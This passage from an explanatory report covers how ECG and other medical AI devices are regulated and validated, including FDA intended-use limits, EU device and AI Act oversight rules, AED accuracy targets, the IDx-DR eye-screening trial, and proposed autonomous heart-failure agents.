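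The agency also accepted many false alarms because follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is otherwise hard to find. It assumed that two in every 1,000 patients have the disease. At that rate, 13.7% of alarms would be correct.

### How an intended-use statement fixes the clinician's role

An intended-use statement specifies which patients the software is for and which decisions its output may inform. The statement for Tempus ECG-PH, which the FDA cleared on 21 August 2026, leaves almost every decision to a clinician. The software looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Hodson (2026) reports that the condition affects about 1% of people and up to 10% of those over 65, and that confirming it typically requires an ultrasound and a catheter in the right side of the heart.

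According to the clearance letter and Tempus's summary, both reproduced by Innolitics, the software is only for patients aged 40 or over who have breathlessness, fatigue, chest pain or swelling and no known pulmonary hypertension. It is not for ECGs with paced rhythms, for monitoring a patient over time, or for use as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. According to the warnings, a negative result does not rule out pulmonary hypertension, and clinicians should not start treatment on the basis of a positive result or order an invasive test on that basis alone.

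Tempus tested the software on 1,016 stored ECGs from three American sites and found a sensitivity of 87.9% and a specificity of 71.5%. It assumed that 5.6% of eligible patients have the disease. Among 10,000 such patients, these figures would give:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 492 | 2,690 |
| Not flagged | 68 | 6,750 |

Only 15.5% of the positive results would be correct, so treating every flagged patient would be indefensible. The negative results are more tempting to rely on because 99% would be correct. A hospital that used them to cancel ultrasounds would avoid many scans but miss 68 people with the condition. The intended-use statement doesn't allow Tempus to sell the software for that purpose, so the company didn't have to show that this use would be safe.

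The sensitivity of 87.9% also depends on a favourable definition. The intended-use statement defines raised pressure as above 20 millimetres of mercury, but for patients who had a catheter test, the sensitivity figure counts only pressures of at least 25 as raised. By the summary's counts, 129 patients fell between these thresholds, and the software flagged 74 of them (57%). Including them lowers the sensitivity to 82.7%.

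Some of the limits are easier to enforce than others. The software requires the patient's age and the date of any previous result, so it can reject people under 40 and repeat tests within a year. It does not take symptoms as an input, so it cannot detect whether a hospital is running it on everyone who has an ECG. American law generally leaves physicians free to use a legally marketed device for other purposes, so the statement restricts the company's marketing much more than it restricts how clinics use the software.

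A category's definition can set the human role for every product in it. The definition for radiology software that moves urgent scans up the queue, reproduced by Innolitics, bars the software from removing any scan from the queue and keeps ordinary care as the default for all patients. A company could not use this category for software that clears normal scans without anyone reading them. Under *21 C.F.R. § 870.2345*, ECG software sold directly to consumers may provide information for identifying arrhythmias but is "not intended to provide a diagnosis". This rule limits what the maker can claim but does not require a clinician to be present when the user reads the result.

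### The authorisation of Queen of Hearts

Queen of Hearts, the network for detecting blocked coronary arteries, received a De Novo authorisation in September 2026. Its maker, Powerful Medical (2026), announced this as the first FDA authorisation of ECG AI designed to detect "acute heart attacks requiring urgent cardiologist review". MedIndexer's *Powerful Medical’s AI heart attack detection model secures FDA approval* (2026) describes the software as an aid for quickly identifying STEMI and equivalent ECG patterns. A De Novo authorisation is different from premarket approval and requires different evidence, although both headlines use the word "approval".

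According to the company, a cardiologist still reviews the case, as a clinician does after an alert from Tempus ECG-PH. But after a heart attack alert, the cardiologist may have minutes to decide whether to call in the catheterisation team, whereas a patient with suspected pulmonary hypertension can usually wait for an ultrasound. A false alarm can therefore trigger an expensive and invasive response before anyone has gathered much other evidence.

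The announcement covers only positive test results. Whether staff may stand down after a negative result is at least as important, because the network missed almost half of the blockages among Swedish patients with chest pain. A warning like the one on Viz HCM would leave that decision to the clinician. Without one, a busy emergency department might treat the lack of an alert as reassurance.

### European device and AI rules

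In the European Union, ECG software must comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves to class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously worsen a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The maker's stated purpose matters as much as in the United States, because it determines which decisions are considered when classifying the software. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The maker must also write a clinical evaluation and keep it up to date.

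The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI that needs such an outside assessment, which it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Makers must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the software, such as hospitals, to follow its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor its performance. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the maker about serious incidents.

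Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a clinician to review every case. A maker could therefore argue that selective review or even autonomous use complies, provided that staff can monitor the system and intervene. Staff who see only flagged recordings would find it hard to fulfil the article's purpose, because they could not notice what the software missed. The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may also achieve little by itself, since training in AI did not prevent the bias in experiments.

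The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. Under either date, Articles 14 and 26 did not yet bind makers or users of ECG software in December 2026, and their obligations still came mainly from the device regulation.

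### Monitoring, incident reports and updates

None of the four special controls for notification software requires the maker to measure accuracy after release. The law would allow such a requirement, since the FDA lists post-market surveillance and patient registries among the controls it can impose on class II devices.

Makers must report harm. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury to which their device may have contributed, or about a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The EU gives makers 15 days for most serious incidents, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health.

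Incident reporting systems work best when the harm is sudden and obviously connected to the device. If Tempus ECG-PH misses someone's pulmonary hypertension, a doctor may diagnose it a year later without knowing that software had read an earlier ECG. Even if every missed case were reported, the maker couldn't calculate sensitivity without also knowing how many ill people the software had correctly flagged. An audit in which a random sample of cleared patients get ultrasounds could provide a proper estimate.

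European device law requires makers to collect and analyse data on each product throughout its lifetime. They must summarise the findings in a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and at least every year for classes IIb and III. A maker that relies mainly on complaints could produce a reassuring report about software that misses disease in many patients, because few of those patients would complain.

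Retraining a network after release can improve its average performance while making it worse for some patients. American companies can agree on future changes with the FDA in a predetermined change control plan, then make them without a new submission. Tempus's plan covers two kinds of change: retraining the network on the original data combined with new data, and supporting more models of ECG machine. Tempus must test each new version by the same protocol as the original, using test data that it keeps separate and targets based on the cleared version's performance. It must also update the label. The plan doesn't allow the network to keep learning while in use.

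Tempus also could not use the plan to remove the clinician. The clearance letter requires a new submission if a departure from the plan leads to a major change in intended use. Turning an alert for further testing into a stand-alone diagnosis would be such a change.

The FDA has used these plans more widely. In June 2026, it created a category of radiology software whose definition includes such a plan (FDA, 2026). Similarly, the AI Act does not require a new assessment for changes to a continuously learning system if the maker specified them in the initial assessment.

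General expectations for monitoring are less settled. The FDA's draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, reproduced by Innolitics, does not bind companies. The FDA placed the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, which could include software that writes ECG reports in free text.

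### Too little evidence or too much delay

Critics who want stricter rules can point out that Viz HCM and Tempus ECG-PH both entered the market based on tests with stored recordings, which cannot show whether alerts change treatment or help patients. In the TRICORDER trial, heart failure diagnoses did not increase when practices received an AI stethoscope, so good accuracy does not guarantee a benefit. RSNA, the radiologists' society, wrote to the FDA that prospective trials of AI devices are still relatively scarce and that most imaging models are trained on retrospective data alone.

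Companies can also pass review with modest targets. Tempus had to show that sensitivity was above 70% and specificity above 60%, allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the true values had been just above those limits, fewer than one in ten alarms would have been right in a population where 5.6% have the disease.

The opposing argument is that review delays tools that could already be helping patients. Records from the FDA and the dates in its decisions give an idea of how long it takes:

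| Product | Route | Received | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai's software for urgent scans | 510(k) | 28 November 2025 | 3 March 2026 | 95 |
| Anumana's ECG software for cardiac amyloidosis | 510(k) | 28 November 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 130 |
| Cardiosense's software for estimating heart pressures | De Novo | 17 November 2025 | 22 May 2026 | 186 |
| Viz HCM | De Novo | 10 January 2023 | 3 August 2023 | 205 |

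Some reviews take longer. Tempus's submission number is lower than Anumana's, which suggests that the FDA first received Tempus's submission by late November 2025, about nine months before clearance. The company may have spent part of that time answering the agency's questions. The FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program can speed up review of promising products on all three routes. Queen of Hearts joined the program in March 2025, according to Powerful Medical, but was authorised only about 18 months later, though the company may have spent much of that time preparing its application.

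RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate framework for models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves. He wants these models to be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial products.

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology company, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already had a clearance for a related product. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* explains that such a company could then have launched a similar product without submitting a notification. In exchange, it would have had to monitor performance after release, disclose more information and train users, according to *Harrison.ai submits FDA petition to increase US access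 to innovative radiology AI*. The special controls would still have applied, but Radiology Business reports that companies could have had more freedom in choosing how to test their products. The FDA would no longer have checked the test results before sale.

The agency refused in a letter dated 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the petition would have been granted automatically for lack of an answer. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency as writing that a previous clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" even in the methods behind the cleared device. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists further reasons, including variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists another notice about the exemption on 16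 September, which may be the formal publication of the refusal that the law requires.

The evidence about delay seems to justify the refusal. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025, about five a week, and cleared one of Harrison.ai's own products in 95 days while the petition was pending. These figures leave out products that companies never submitted because of the cost, but they don't suggest that review is keeping most software off the market.

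One of the FDA's criteria for exemptions would be even harder for notification software to meet. The agency considers whether users would readily detect a harmful change in a device before it hurt anyone, or whether such a change would add little risk. A clinician cannot tell from the trace that an updated network has begun to miss more patients with low ejection fraction. Monitoring could reveal the change, but Harrison.ai had offered monitoring only in return for the exemption. The FDA could require monitoring of cleared products without exempting them from review.

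## Evidence behind devices that act without a clinician

Some devices classify heart rhythms and act on the result without a clinician reading the trace. An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind found in workplaces and schools, analyses the rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether to advise a shock. An implanted defibrillator monitors the rhythm from inside the body for years and delivers a shock itself if it detects a dangerous rhythm.

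A shock can help only if the ventricles are quivering and pumping no blood (ventricular fibrillation) or beating too fast to produce a pulse (pulseless ventricular tachycardia). *Fully Convolutional Deep Neural Networks with Optimized Hyperparameters* reports that these two rhythms make up 10% to 30% of the first rhythms in cardiac arrests outside hospital. In any other rhythm, a shock may harm the patient.

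### How an external defibrillator reaches a result

The Powerheart AEDs described in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) are only for people who are unresponsive, have no pulse and are not breathing normally, so a rescuer checks for these signs first. The rescuer then sticks two pads to the person's chest, which record a single-lead ECG and can deliver the shock.

Philips (2017) says its software checks that the pads have good contact, detects interference, and identifies the rhythm. The main rhythm categories depend on the height and rate of the waves. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*, counted fibrillation as shockable if its waves were taller than 0.2 millivolts, and ventricular tachycardia if it reached 150 beats a minute. They classed a trace with waves below 0.1 millivolts for more than four seconds as asystole,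 which a shock cannot treat.

If the software detects a shockable rhythm, a semi-automatic AED prompts the rescuer to press a button, while a fully automatic one delivers the shock itself. Neither requires the rescuer to interpret the ECG.

Most AEDs need a pause in chest compressions to read the rhythm, because compressions produce electrical interference at frequencies similar to those of fibrillation. In *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, one maker's algorithm recognised all the ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings but only 72% after researchers added this interference. However, longer pauses before a shock are associated with lower survival.

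Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, trained three small neural networks to analyze heart rhythm without pausing CPR. One network classifies the rhythm and a second checks the answer; if they disagree, the system reports the result as "indeterminate". On recordings from 464 people, the system met the accuracy targets that could be assessed when the interference was as strong as the heart signal, but not when it was twice as strong.

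### The 1997 accuracy targets

The American Heart Association published targets for AEDs in 1997. According to Lim and colleagues, the current international standard for defibrillators, IEC 60601-2-4, repeats them. The FDA's summary gives these figures:

| Rhythm | Right response | Minimum test samples | Target accuracy | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | Shock | 200 | Over 90% | 87% |
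| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | 50 | Over 75% | 67% |
| Normal sinus rhythm | No shock | 100 | Over 99% | 97% |
| Atrial fibrillation, heart block and similar | No shock | 30 | Over 95% | 88% |
| Asystole | No shock | 100 | Over 95% | 92% |

The target is a sensitivity for the two shockable rhythms and a specificity for the others. Makers must also report results on 25 samples each of fine (low-amplitude) ventricular fibrillation and slower ventricular tachycardia, but the association set no target for these two rhythms because the benefit of a shock is less clear.

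*Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010), written by three FDA scientists, explains that normal rhythm has the strictest target because a shock could disrupt a working heart. Three experts should agree on the rhythm in every test recording, and the recordings should be free of interference.

These targets are not very demanding. A device can meet them while missing almost one in ten cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, which is fatal without a shock.

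### Results in real cardiac arrests

Cardiac Science, the maker of Powerheart, reviewed recordings from rescues between 1999 and 2016. Its software met all five targets. It advised a shock in over 93% of 1,035 analyses of coarse fibrillation and in none of 428 analyses of normal rhythm. It did much worse on fine fibrillation, advising a shock in only 56% of 229 analyses.

Didon and colleagues studied 285 cardiac arrests in which the Paris Fire Brigade used AEDs that can analyse the rhythm during compressions and then confirm a shockable result in a short pause. The devices advised a shock in 657 of 692 analyses of fibrillation (94.9%) and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. Didon works for Schiller, which makes the devices.

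The reported sensitivity is probably too high, because the study included only patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at the first analysis, which left out anyone whose fibrillation it missed at that point. However, a miss may only delay treatment, since the device repeats its analysis at least every two minutes.

Results for children are less certain. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of cardiac arrests in children, the software missed 9 of 85 shockable rhythms and wrongly classified 3 of 1,515 other rhythms as shockable. It missed four of the six cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia.

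Unusual rhythms can also cause inappropriate shocks. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose ventricles had briefly stopped beating while his atria kept quivering. The AED misclassified the small atrial waves as ventricular fibrillation. Its minimum wave height was 0.08 millivolts, lower than on other AEDs.

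Many device failures do not involve misreading the rhythm. Cardiac Science investigated 19 deaths reported between January 2014 and August 2016. It attributed 11 to users who had not properly removed the pads from their liner, five to users who pressed the shock button too early, and three to damaged speakers. Cardiac Science was investigating its own devices, and a death after a missed rhythm may look like an ordinary failed resuscitation, so complaints are a poor way to count classification errors. The ECGs stored in the devices are a better source.

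Equipment faults were also the main reason the FDA tightened its rules. In *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015), the agency agreed that many AEDs worked well in clinical use, but it still required premarket approval because makers had not had to report many of the design and manufacturing changes that later led to recalls.

### Implanted defibrillators

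An implanted defibrillator acts with no bystander to confirm that the patient has collapsed. It monitors the heart continuously, mostly while the patient is awake and well. These devices also need premarket approval, which Medtronic's Aurora system received in October 2023, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2023).

In MADIT II, a trial in people with weak hearts after a heart attack, 83 of 719 patients with an implanted defibrillator (11.5%) received at least one inappropriate shock. The most common cause was atrial fibrillation, which can make the ventricles beat fast enough to resemble ventricular tachycardia.

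Better settings can prevent many of these errors. MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, compared conventional settings with settings that delayed treatment for longer or triggered it only at faster heart rates. The new settings reduced first inappropriate treatments by more than three-quarters, and deaths did not rise.

### Why shock decisions suit autonomy

An AED either advises a shock or does not, and it can analyse the rhythm again soon afterwards. Treating atrial fibrillation involves more choices, because a clinician must weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding before prescribing an anticoagulant. A positive result for low ejection fraction is simpler to act on, because it leads to an ultrasound. Software could order the scan itself without much risk to the patient, but letting it cancel scans would be riskier.

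AEDs are also meant for a very narrow group of patients. Krauthamer and colleagues consider a device with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, used on adults with apparent cardiac arrest in hospital, 23% of whom had a shockable rhythm. When the device advises a shock, the advice is correct 96.4% of the time. If the same device were used on everyone who fainted, and one in 1,000 had a shockable rhythm, the advice would be correct only 8% of the time. Software for atrial fibrillation or low ejection fraction is often used in groups where most people are healthy.

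The reference standard for shockable rhythms is fairly clear because experts can see coarse ventricular fibrillation on the trace, but Didon and colleagues excluded rhythms on which their three physicians could not agree. Atrial fibrillation is also visible, but the two SAFER cardiologists often disagreed about it on single-lead recordings. For low ejection fraction, ultrasound provides a standard that doesn't depend on reading the ECG, as long as people whom the software clears are also scanned.

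The strongest reason for autonomy is the danger of delay. According to the FDA's Powerheart summary, survival from ventricular fibrillation falls by 7% to 10% with every minute before a shock. Waiting for a clinician to read the trace could therefore do more harm than the software's errors. Atrial fibrillation and low ejection fraction found by screening can usually wait hours or days for a review, so any case for autonomy there has to rest on cost or a shortage of clinicians.

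### The trial of autonomous eye screening

In 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The main argument for it was that too few people with diabetes had their eyes examined. Fewer than half have examinations as often as recommended, and without the software many would have none.

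In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic retinopathy. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices, the setting where the software would be used. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rated a picture too poor to use, it prompted staff to retake it.

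Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of each retina. Three readers at an independent centre graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final.

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval | Level to rule out |
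|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets, but the statistical tests used the lower levels in the last column. The trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but did not show that it was above 85%, because the confidence interval extends below 85%.

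The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. It also gave no result for 33 people because of poor pictures, and ten of them had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower sensitivity to about 83%, though a practice could avoid those misses by referring everyone without a usable picture.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to less expert photography, a less selected group of patients, and a reference standard that covered more of the retina than the images the software analyzed. Similar problems arise when ECG software moves from stored hospital recordings to ordinary clinics.

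A sensitivity of 87.2% still compares well with that of ophthalmologists, who averaged 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies. But an ophthalmologist can notice other diseases. The software did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. An ECG program that looks only for atrial fibrillation could likewise clear someone who is having a heart attack.

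The evidence since then is mostly about access. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, now called LumineticsCore, and accepts legal liability for its results. Neither figure measures how many cases the software misses in everyday use.

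Changes to the equipment have led to new trials. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study in which the company tested a handheld camera at eight primary care practices. The camera takes one picture per eye instead of two. A competitor has also run trials. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three prospective trials with more than 1,200 patients.

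### How many cases prove a low miss rate

The eye software detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form. That sounds reassuring, but 16 patients are too few to prove that it rarely misses the disease. If software misses a share *p* of ill patients, the chance that it detects all *n* of them in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

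(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 16 patients, the approximation gives 19%, and the exact figure is 17%. The approximation is more accurate for larger samples. In an early trial, Powerheart's software detected all 92 shockable episodes, so its miss rate could have been as high as 3.3%. This closely matches the lower limit of 96.8% for sensitivity in the FDA's summary. The true uncertainty is greater if several episodes came from the same patient, because those episodes are likely to look alike.

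The table shows how many people a trial would need if the software made no mistakes. The last column uses the share of patients in Carter and colleagues' test who had low ejection fraction.

| Miss rate to rule out | Ill patients needed | People screened if 1% are ill | People screened if 7.9% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 3,000 | 380 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 3,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 38,000 |

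Even very good software could fail such a test. If it missed one ill patient in 2,000 on average, it would have only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000. A trial that allowed for a few misses would have to be even larger.

The reference standard would also have to be almost perfect. If it wrongly labelled one in 1,000 healthy people as ill in the trial of 300,000, a perfect program would appear to miss 9% of cases.

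The meaning of a miss rate also depends on which patients are included. DeepRhythmAI's 3.2 missed diagnoses per 1,000 patients are out of everyone monitored, including people with no arrhythmia. If 1% of the people screened are ill, software that misses one case per 1,000 people screened misses one in ten of those who are ill.

Requiring a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would have kept both AEDs and the eye software off the market. Their misses were acceptable because the likely alternative was a fatal delay in defibrillation or no eye examination. If clinicians already review every ECG, the ECG software should have to match their miss rate, which a trial can test by comparing the two directly.

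### Current proposals for autonomous heart care

The most ambitious current project is ADVOCATE, a four-year programme to develop AI agents for people with heart failure. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is spending up to $62.7 million on it. ARPA-H wants the agents to go well beyond reading ECGs by writing and changing prescriptions, helping with diagnosis and calling in a clinician when necessary. Three teams are building agents and must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

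Stanford University is building a separate AI system to supervise the agents and detect unsafe recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that the programme's manager, Haider Warraich, considers this the harder part. A supervisor could catch a dose that breaks a known rule, but it would be less useful if it missed the same problems as the agents.

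Atman Health, one of the three teams, uses a language model to talk to patients and interpret their records, but leaves treatment decisions to a system of written rules with more than 9,000 clinical criteria. Hodson (2026) reports its planned steps:

1. A study at one hospital in "shadow mode", in which the software runs silently beside clinicians and nobody acts on its output.
2. An application at month 12 for an investigational device exemption, which allows a company to test an unauthorised device on patients.
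3. A De Novo request to the FDA within 24 months.

Powerheart's early trial is a precedent for running a device silently before letting it act. In the first phase, the device only detected arrhythmias, and it delivered shocks later. After the first 15 patients, the developers changed the algorithm and excluded those patients' results. The silent phase let them fix the software before it could shock anyone.

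This approach suits an AED better than a heart failure agent. Experts can tell from a stored trace whether a shock would have been right. If an agent recommends a higher dose than the clinician prescribes, nobody finds out what the higher dose would have done. Silent running also can't show whether patients would follow the agent's advice or tell it about side effects. Answering those questions requires a trial in which the agent treats patients, and Atman's schedule leaves at most a year for one between the exemption application and the De Novo request. Ruling out a serious harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 treated patients with no such harm.

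Another agent, Sentinel, already has published results, but they cover home measurements of blood pressure, oxygen and weight rather than ECGs. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) ran it on 500 past readings from 340 patients of AnsibleHealth, the company that built it. Sentinel looked up each patient's records and rated the reading as an emergency, urgent, worth monitoring or not an issue. Three clinicians from a panel of six independently rated each reading, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

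Sentinel recognised 23 of 24 emergencies. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 79% to 99.9%. It also missed 12 of the 104 readings that the majority considered urgent or an emergency. It called 56 readings emergencies, and the majority agreed on 23 of them.

The larger problem is the reference standard. All three clinicians gave the same rating for only 214 of the 500 readings (42.8%). They gave three different ratings for another 33, which Kim and colleagues left out of the main accuracy figures.

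Kim and colleagues also compared each clinician with the other two who had rated the same reading. The clinicians together detected 24 of 40 emergencies (60%), and Sentinel detected 39. The 40 include repeats, because an emergency counted three times if all three clinicians agreed on it and once if they split two to one. Since there were 24 emergencies by majority vote, the clinicians must have all agreed on eight and split on 16. Each of their 16 "misses" was therefore one person disagreeing with two colleagues, and the study did not follow patients to see who was right.

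Two physicians later reviewed the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they judged none of those ratings clearly excessive. But they had seen Sentinel's full reasoning before deciding, so automation bias may have influenced them.
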